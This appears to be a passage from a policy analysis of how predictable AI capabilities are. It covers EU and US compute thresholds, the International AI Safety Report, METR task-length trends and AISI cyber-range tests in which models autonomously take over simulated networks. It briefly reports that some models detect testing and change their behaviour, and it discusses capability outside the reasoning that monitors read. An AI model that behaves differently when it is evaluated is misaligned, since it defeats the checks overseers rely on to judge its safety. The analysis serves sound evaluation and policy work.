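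Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but also described drawbacks. Pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A trigger based on loss would therefore miss capabilities gained at that stage, and the other possible triggers have gaps too.

| Trigger | Can a company know it before training? | What it can miss |
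|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Gains from better algorithms, or from tools and prompts added later |
| Pre-training loss | Roughly, from small trial runs | Skills gained in reinforcement learning or after release |
| Capability tests | No | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Number of users | No | Dangerous models that few people use |

### How many models cross the thresholds, and proposals to move them

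In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially above 10^25, and researchers estimated that a few others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, also exceeded that level.

Counts for 2026 are higher but inconsistent. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), on the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, gives more than 30 models above 10^25, while an April article on the same site gives 12 "notable" ones. Both credit Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. The word "notable" may explain some of the difference, but neither figure is firm, because companies usually keep their compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these estimates have been too high for at least one major developer. The secrecy also makes it hard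 to say how many models exceed 10^26.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

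A higher compute threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer close to the frontier. But if the Commission raised it to 10^26, the legal presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models could still meet the law's definition of high-impact capabilities, but someone would have to show this through tests. The burden of proof, which the law now places on the company, would largely shift to the Commission.

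In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, though the claim is also good publicity for Anthropic.

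David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers. He said it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations used by leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, since some frontier models had used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. Sacks's point about smaller developers is stronger. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost roughly half as much by late 2026. Many more companies could afford that, and how much the rule would hurt them depends on whether crossing the threshold means filling in a form or paying for months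 of testing.

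## What did the International AI Safety Report conclude about predicting capabilities?

People who disagreed about compute thresholds also disagreed about how far anyone can predict what a larger model will do. The governments at Bletchley had called capabilities "hard to predict" without citing evidence, but they also supported a scientific report to collect some. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it (UK government, 2025). In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says the inspiration was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

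The report has come out in several editions, most of them timed for a summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), presented the work of 96 experts in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Two shorter Key Updates appeared in October and November 2025. The second full report, with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026, shortly before the summit in India.

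### Independent experts who recommend no policies

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of the report's advisory panel. China's member was Yi Zeng, who had chaired the Bletchley session on unpredictable advances. The panel helped shape the interim report and commented on a nearly final draft. Members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the end. The experts had the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

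The project still had close ties to the British government. Its secretariat sat inside the AI Safety Institute, which was founded to minimise surprise from AI advances. Four of the eight outside reviewers of the UK discussion paper (Bengio, Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan) also worked on the interim report. The two documents' agreement about unpredictability is therefore not fully independent confirmation, although the interim report cited far more research than the discussion paper.

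Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. By January 2025 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The interim reference list marks work from AI companies with an asterisk, and both studies cited for the best-known scaling law have one. The mark is useful because companies benefit if investors believe that spending more on training brings reliable gains.

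The experts wrote that they wouldn't comment on which policies suit the risks they described, so a government that relies on their findings has to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

The experts didn't keep entirely to this rule and made some mild recommendations. They wrote in the interim report that governance "processes need to take into account" the techniques that improve models after training. In its conclusion they invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off precautions against serious harm. They inferred from it an urgent need to build consensus and to spend money on understanding and addressing the risks.

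### Prediction in the interim report

Bengio's interim report began with the difficulty that nobody observes a capability directly, which the British officials had not addressed. Researchers see what a model does in particular situations and infer what it can do in general. They may miss an ability because they haven't found the right prompt, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, or they may credit a model with an ability that disappears when someone rewords the question.

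The International AI Safety Report distinguished predicting average performance before training, which improves reliably with scale, from predicting particular abilities. It called it "unclear whether we can currently reliably predict far in advance" if and when a specific ability will appear. This is much more careful than the UK paper's "We cannot predict", and it leaves open the possibility of reliable forecasts shortly before a training run ends.

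The experts then discussed abilities that appear suddenly, such as adding long numbers, and concluded that new abilities, including harmful ones, "may emerge unexpectedly". Their next paragraph reports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many jumps disappear under smoother measures. The experts sensibly concluded from this, as the British officials had not, that researchers may be able to predict seemingly sudden abilities further ahead once they find better measures. They wrote that it was an open question whether this would work for the new abilities of new models.

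The International AI Safety Report also discussed inverse scaling, where models get worse at a task as they grow. For example, when asked to complete a famous phrase with a different ending, a larger model is more likely to repeat the familiar version because it has memorised the phrase better. Some of these declines reverse in still larger models, as happened with GPT-4 on the Hindsight Neglect task, so forecasters can't safely assume that a decline will continue.

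The International AI Safety Report offers less evidence in its chapter on testing. The chapter states that scientists "are often surprised" by the capabilities and impacts of AI systems, but it cites no study and gives no count of such cases.

The panel recorded disagreement only from its Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, and his objections did not concern prediction. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and asked for more on the effects of AI on society and on human rights assessments.

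### What changed by January 2025

The table compares what the experts wrote in the two editions on each of the four meanings of "unforeseen".

| Question | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict a specific ability before training? | Unclear, at least far in advance | Difficult, though recent research had made some progress |
| Do abilities appear suddenly with scale? | Sometimes; researchers disputed how much depends on the measure | Sometimes; researchers disputed what "emergent" means |
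| Do people find abilities after release? | Often, for example through new prompts | Yes, and they can also add ability by spending more computation on each question |
| How fast will progress be? | Anything from slow to extremely rapid | The same range |

On the first question, the experts had become slightly more confident that prediction is difficult and slightly more hopeful that it would improve. They cited two studies as evidence of progress.

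The later passage treated the dispute over sudden jumps as one about definitions, whereas the earlier dispute was about measurement. Under some definitions, an ability is emergent only if it appears suddenly or unpredictably, while under others it only has to appear as models grow, without anyone having deliberately built it in. The second kind of definition covers far more abilities and doesn't imply that anyone was surprised. The experts also left out the earlier inference that harmful abilities may emerge unexpectedly, as well as the discussion of inverse scaling. On its own, the later passage gives readers less reason to fear that a dangerous ability will appear suddenly.

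The International AI Safety Report cited statistical analysis of past improvements on AI tests, which suggests that sudden, large gains are unlikely but can't rule them out. According to the report, the data are very limited because conceptual breakthroughs are rare, so there are few past cases from which to estimate how often they happen.

### Ability that depends on how much a user spends

The biggest change between the two editions came from a new way of improving models. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Letting such a model work longer on a question usually produces a better answer. The experts called this inference scaling, because inference is the stage at which a finished model produces answers.

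The International AI Safety Report gave the example of a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 answered 33% correctly in June 2023, a little better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and an early version of o1 reached 70% four months later, about the same as people with a doctorate in the relevant subject. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83% and GPT-4o 13%.

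Two studies cited in the January edition found that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent on each problem:

score ≈ a + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is that computation, and a and b depend on the model and the test. If ten times as much computation adds eight points, a hundred times as much adds about sixteen. This is a smooth curve that a forecaster can extend, much like the curve for training loss, so inference scaling doesn't make abilities jump.

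A finished model's abilities are harder to assess because they depend on how much someone is willing to pay to run it. A developer tests a model before release with a given budget, and a user with a larger budget may later get more out of it. Falling prices add to the problem. According to the experts, generating a million words at the level of GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022 and about $1 a year later with a smaller model of equal performance. An ability that is too expensive to matter during testing may therefore be cheap soon afterwards.

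The experts listed this, along with fine-tuning and tools, among the main challenges for policymakers. They wrote that it will be difficult to design policy "robust to this kind of continuous change". The UK discussion paper had made the same argument about cheap improvements after training, with weaker evidence. But the experts' estimate of the gains had become more cautious. In January 2025 they estimated that the techniques Davidson and colleagues had reviewed were equivalent to about five times the original training compute, and they dropped the higher figures they had given in May 2024.

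The experts stopped writing the January edition on 5 December 2024. Soon afterwards, before it came out, OpenAI announced results for o3, the successor to o1. In a note at the front, Bengio described a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". This is a clear case of progress that came sooner than experts expected, and it is more credible than most because Bengio admits that he was wrong. However, the experts had already identified extra computation at the time of use as a promising way to improve models, so they foresaw the direction of progress but not its speed. Bengio also noted that nobody outside the company yet knew how well o3 did on open-ended work.

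The October 2025 update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the 2026 edition put still more weight on improvements after initial training. Computer Weekly quotes the experts as calling the overall trajectory "deeply uncertain", so two more years of evidence hadn't narrowed the range of plausible futures by much.

The 2026 edition added another reason why testers may miss abilities. According to the launch announcement, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Previously the main worry was that testers hadn't tried the right prompt or tool. Trying more prompts of the same kind won't help much if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so testers need ways to make tests indistinguishable from real use.

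### Trends the experts were willing to extend

The experts treated the inputs to AI progress as fairly predictable. In the January 2025 edition, they estimated that the compute used to train the leading models had grown about fourfold a year, training data 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold, though they were less certain of the last figure. If the trend in compute continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030.

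The International AI Safety Report checked the longer projection against four physical limits: electricity, chip production, data, and the time it takes to move information between chips. It concluded that growth at this rate was probably feasible until 2030 if companies kept investing, and was more likely to become infeasible after that. This forecast is useful because governments can monitor each of its conditions.

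The experts were less confident at each step from these inputs to what models can do. The scaling law for loss has held as training compute grew by factors of a million to a billion, but it is an observed pattern and is not guaranteed to continue. The experts disagreed about whether scores on broad tests show real understanding, and they found it unclear how much abilities that matter outside tests would improve with more compute.

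Much of the contributors' disagreement about the pace of progress comes from different views of what progress requires. Some thought that more resources and refinements of existing methods could produce AI at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. If so, forecasting mainly means extrapolating current trends. Others thought that current systems lack common sense or an understanding of cause and effect, and that only new ideas could supply it. Extrapolation can't predict when those ideas will arrive. Both groups could accept that specific abilities are hard to predict while expecting very different futures.

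The International AI Safety Report also noted that AI might change the rate of AI progress. It cited an experiment in which AI agents and human engineers worked on AI research problems. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better with eight hours or more. Little research had examined how help from AI agents would affect the speed of the whole field, so forecasters had no established way to account for it.

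In one passage about the pace of progress, the International AI Safety Report claims more than its evidence supports. It says advances have often exceeded experts' expectations, and gives as an example MATH, a test of mathematical problems on which the best scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. That rise was fast, but to show that it was also unexpected, the report needed to compare it with a forecast, which a forecasting competition like Jacob Steinhardt's could have provided.

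### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known argument is the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, and a new ability can become a risk before researchers have had time to measure it, so officials often have to decide with little evidence. Measures taken straight away may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late for any measure to work.

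The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 explains the dilemma in two ways. Its key findings attribute it to the "pace and unpredictability" of progress, while its executive summary attributes it to pace alone. The summary's example is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Unforeseen abilities had little to do with this, since anyone who tried ChatGPT in its first week could see that it wrote passable essays. The difficulty was that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, while schools are slow to change how they assess students.

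A simple calculation separates the two causes. Suppose that researchers need e months after an ability appears to establish that it is dangerous, that a government then needs m months to put a measure in place, and that widespread harm begins after h months. A government that waits for evidence is too late if

e + m > h.

If evidence takes 6 months to gather, a measure takes 12 months to prepare and harm takes 12 months to spread, the measure arrives six months late. If officials had foreseen the ability, they could have prepared the measure in advance and acted in about month six. But if the evidence takes 15 months, foreseeing the ability isn't enough, because nobody can study the harm until people are using the ability. If harm takes five years to spread, there is time to respond even to an ability nobody foresaw.

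The dilemma therefore depends mainly on how fast AI advances and how slowly evidence about harm arrives. It would still hold if the word "unpredictability" were removed, but very little of it would remain without "pace".

The strongest version of the argument depends more on unpredictability. The experts wrote that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leap suddenly. But in the body of the report they judged large sudden gains unlikely, which weakens that example. Their discussion of open models contains a better one, because measures taken after a model's release may be useless even if the model improved gradually.

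By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had shifted their emphasis to evidence. Their executive summary described systems that rapidly become more capable while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They didn't mention unpredictable capabilities in this version, which is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's record as a forecaster.

Evidence of what models can do has sometimes arrived quickly. In May 2024 the experts found no strong evidence that existing systems made biological weapons easier to obtain. Eight months later they reported new tests in which a system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access. By then, one company had raised its assessment of the risk from "low" to "medium". It is much harder to establish whether this ability leads to attacks, because an attacker still needs materials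 and skill, and much of the relevant research is classified.

Several causes of slow evidence can be changed. The experts wrote in the January edition that companies share little about their models before release and that banks and other institutions hesitate to admit that AI has helped someone defraud them. Without predicting any capability, a government could require companies to report such things, which would reduce e in the calculation above.

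### The cost of acting early

People who oppose early regulation often argue that it has drawbacks of its own, and the International AI Safety Report accepted this as one side of the dilemma. In January 2025 it warned that early measures might turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. Its 2026 warning about "entrenching" ineffective measures was more serious, because a bad rule that is hard to remove can also keep out a better one. The EU's compute threshold may become an example if critics are right that it is out of date and the Commission leaves it unchanged.

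In its chapter on how developers build AI, the International AI Safety Report describes advances as rapid and "difficult to predict", which makes it hard to write rules that will remain useful. A government that can't foresee the next generation of models has reason to prepare for it, but its preparations may not suit those models.

The experts described two kinds of system that might reduce the dilemma, without recommending either. In one, specific safeguards take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. For example, a company might agree to restrict access to a model once tests show that it can help a novice make a weapon. This keeps the burden of early action low, because the safeguards apply only once there is evidence. Like the Seoul thresholds, this approach covers only dangers that someone has already listed, and the safeguards have to be ready when the test result comes in.

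The other kind of system requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. This deals better with unknown abilities, because doubt about a model's safety counts against its release. But the experts also wrote that ensuring an AI system lacks an ability is particularly challenging, since results depend so much on the examples and prompts testers choose. A strict version of the rule could block almost every new model, and a lenient one would let through abilities that testers missed. The experts claimed only that these systems "may reduce" the dilemma, which seems right.

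The International AI Safety Report described the benefits of general-purpose AI as vast but left them outside its scope, and told policymakers to consider both benefits and risks. A reader can therefore learn from it what might go wrong if governments wait to act, but not how much people would lose if governments held back a safe and useful model for a year. Seoighe's complaint about the report's tone is partly about the decision to leave out the benefits.

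### How governments have used the report

Governments wanted the report mainly to prepare for their meetings. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* presented the interim edition as a way to inform discussions at Seoul. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, wrote in a joint foreword that the full edition laid the foundation for the talks in Paris and that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". About two weeks later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, citing crime and national security, reasons that didn't depend on the report's findings on prediction.

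Most of the measures covered in earlier sections came too early to draw on the report. Biden's order, the British institute and the EU's compute threshold all date from the last three months of 2023, at least five months before the interim edition. Trump revoked Biden's order nine days before the first full edition came out. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, could have drawn on the report, and its measures on open-ended testing and on monitoring after release fit the report's findings well. But the drafters could have reached the same ideas without the report, because the same research was available to them.

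The evidence dilemma has spread further than the detailed findings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, attributes the dilemma to "rapid and often unpredictable advancements". The International AI Safety Report's experts had left this unpredictability out of their own executive summary. The ITU report uses the dilemma to explain why governments find it hard to prepare for long-term risks, but does not argue from it for a particular rule. Australia's industry department is similarly restrained. It introduces the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, as scientific information to support informed policymaking, and notes that the report makes no specific recommendations.

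The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on safeguards and risk management, found only a few governance frameworks for general-purpose AI worldwide, and these focused largely on transparency and risk assessment (Bengio, 2025). Both kinds of rule produce evidence, so they suit a government facing the dilemma better than a ban would, whether or not the officials who wrote them had the report in mind.

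## Have capabilities since 2023 been as hard to foresee as the documents said?

The International AI Safety Report said in January 2025 that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Two series of tests now make it possible to check how well people can foresee what AI models will do. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task the models can complete on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded to minimise surprise, measures how well they can hack. In both series, ability grew along a fairly regular curve that forecasters could extend, but the models of 2026 exceeded most of these extrapolations.

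### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers describe fitting an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

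P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, and the agent usually finishes it several times faster than a person.

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found shorter doubling times for more recent periods. One way to check these rates is to extend each from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025 and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

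| Period covered by the fit | Doubling time | Implied horizon on 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 8.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 10.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15.1 hours |

An early version of Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Projecting from the fastest growth rate came close to this figure, but the projection from the seven-month doubling trend was too low by almost half after only four and a half months.

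The seven-month trend was less accurate over a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. At four doublings from there, the trend would have reached 16 hours in April 2027, a year later than it happened. METR had noted in its original report that the pace might have increased in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that only six data points supported this. Anyone who extended the faster rate in 2025 would have forecast well, but from very little evidence.

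All these figures are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to about twelve, and people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so the other durations are estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. These errors would inflate the horizons of the most capable models most, so they may account for part of the recent acceleration. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because AISI finds a similar acceleration on different tasks.

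A time horizon also predicts average performance but is little help in predicting the result on any single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster could have accurately predicted its overall success rate without knowing which tasks it would fail. Ganguli and colleagues described this combination of predictable overall performance and unpredictable specific results in 2022, and theirs is still a good short account of what developers can and can't predict before training.

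### Forecasts that turned out too low

Early in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 still had the longest measured horizon, a METR researcher published forecasts for the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

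A second forecast concerned what models can do without writing out intermediate steps, which matters because developers monitor models partly by reading those steps. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the 50% time horizon for this kind of work could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would exceed the 2028 forecast of 7 minutes, more than a year early.

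People who underestimated progress have more reason to write about it than people whose forecasts were about right, so these cases probably exaggerate how often forecasters were wrong. AISI's record is better evidence because the institute updates its estimates whatever they show. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models released that spring then beat both rates by a wide margin. The trend changed even though it had been well supported, as leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

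At least one forecast did well. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a METR horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model. The prediction came from comparing 19 models' METR horizons with their combined scores on other tests. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't show whether it was too low. Donahue's method needs test scores from a finished model, so it could help a government that wants an early estimate but not a developer deciding whether to start a training run.

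Predicting particular skills before training is harder. Van Adrichem and colleagues' technique of giving small models measured hints comes closer to solving this problem, but it works only for tests that already exist.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent speed of AI progress to companies using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning. That share can't keep rising so quickly once it is large, so the post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's tasks can't show whether the prediction is right, because the group considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

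### The British institute's hacking tests

AISI tests whether models can plan and carry out attacks by themselves on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. No defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but that it was not yet known whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

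It then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no deliberately planted route.

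| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before.

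The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team responding to the attack. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details or internet connection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

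The setup error weakens the evidence that the models can break into a hardened company from outside. It does much less to explain the difference between the models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start. The institute noted that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or better prompts, and described the overall result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Whether the companies had aimed for the skill

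A developer can create hacking skill without intending to if it arises as a by-product of general improvement, which was the concern in the 2023 documents. A company that trains a model to hack knows which skill it is trying to improve, so only the size of the gain can surprise it.

Accounts differ on whether Mythos Preview's hacking skills were trained deliberately. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's own reports, the company had mostly been making its model smarter and better at coding, and the hacking skills came along more or less incidentally. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI takes a similar view of the wider trend. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead suggests that Mythos was the first model whose developer had seriously used reinforcement learning to teach hacking. This is a guess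 about unpublished training methods, but so is much of the opposing case, since outsiders have only the company's word. They could settle the question only by seeing which tasks the model had practised.

There is better evidence about timing. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests "over the past few days" had shown large advances in Astra's coding and hacking. The night before, the company had concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest risk level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

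OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. If it had confidently forecast the result, it would have put the rules in place first, so the announcement is good evidence that OpenAI learned of the ability by testing a partly developed model. But it had published the first version of its risk framework in December 2023, so it had long expected to face the question at some point. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer.

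### Crossing a threshold, and breaking a trend

An all-or-nothing result can't establish a sudden jump in capability, even when one model fails completely and another succeeds completely, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 times in 10. Counting only finished attacks makes this look like a new ability, although the average number of steps completed rose by about a third.

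The arithmetic resembles Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about test scores. If an attack needs 32 steps and each works with probability q, independently of the others, the whole attack works with probability q^32, which is about 3% for q = 0.90 and 52% for q = 0.98. Real attacks are less simple, because a model can retry a failed step or find another route, but a small gain in reliability at each step can still raise the chance of success from very low to about even.

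*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also compares the two OpenAI models. It records a sharp overall increase in hacking ability but smaller differences on short tasks that test one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 100% against 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% against 51% on evading detection. The first two pairs of scores are too close to the maximum to show a large difference, so they don't prove that the underlying gain was small. They do show that the older model already had most of the component skills.

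A discontinuity would be a departure from the trend on a measure that can register partial progress. Mythos Preview is the best candidate. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, which had risen along a straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places the model about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two* finds a large jump on an index of general ability too, which fits the view that hacking skill rose along with general ability.

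In the spring AISI couldn't tell whether these models were a one-off break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. By December it saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing, and the NCSC titled its own assessment *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

This is a break in a trend over time, whereas the "emergent abilities" of Wei and colleagues are jumps that appear as models get larger. METR, AISI and Epoch AI all plot ability against release date, and companies usually keep their training compute secret. The public evidence from 2026 is therefore little help in judging whether skills jump with scale, and the documents that mentioned such jumps are no better or worse supported than they were in 2023.

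Either kind of change can surprise a regulator. When ability breaks from its trend, the old curve doesn't help officials predict the break, and they need several more models before they can tell what the new curve is. A smooth trend is predictable, but only to someone who is measuring the right thing and knows how fast it is moving. Suppose officials want a new rule ready before models can handle tasks four times as long as today's. AISI's November 2025 estimate would have given them 16 months, and its estimate three months later just over nine. Tests also take time to write. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubled during the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy.

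### Abilities that testers found late

AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version, which never finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute later received a newer version, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain either improvement alone, but Epoch AI's index also shows a large gap between the versions. Epoch AI identifies the stronger one as the model Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April. So the institute's first published results understated the abilities of a model that companies were already using.

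In that case, customers received a better version than the one testers had examined, so nobody had overlooked a hidden capability. A government could solve this problem by requiring companies to submit the version they intend to release.

GPT-6 Astra is closer to what the British discussion paper meant by surprising capabilities that testing had missed. In its September assessment, Irregular wrote that the model's observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, when the model was already on sale, AISI had watched it take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error helped the model in AISI's test. But OpenAI had also reported successes against hardened software before the release, so the outside tester failed to find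 an ability that the developer had already seen. A government that relies on a single outside test could miss an ability in the same way.

Testers can also miss an ability by giving a model too little compute, as the International AI Safety Report had warned. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the cyber ranges and still expects models would do better with more.

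### Overstated and understated

The strongest evidence that the documents overstated how hard capabilities are to foresee is that they had already named the one that alarmed officials in 2026, hacking. The governments at Bletchley singled out cybersecurity, the G7 listed offensive hacking among the abilities to test for, and Biden's order included automated cyberattacks in its definition of a dangerous model. Trump's order of June 2026 could therefore direct agencies to test for this ability without arguing that AI might develop unforeseen capabilities.

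Some capabilities that looked new in 2026 were also older than they seemed. After Anthropic gave companies Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI thinks a surge in spending may explain much of this, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been checked by other AI tools. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the clear advance was in turning flaws into working attacks.

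The claim that users often discover new abilities only after release also looks too strong for this case. OpenAI recognised Astra's hacking skill weeks before it sold the model, because it was looking for that skill.

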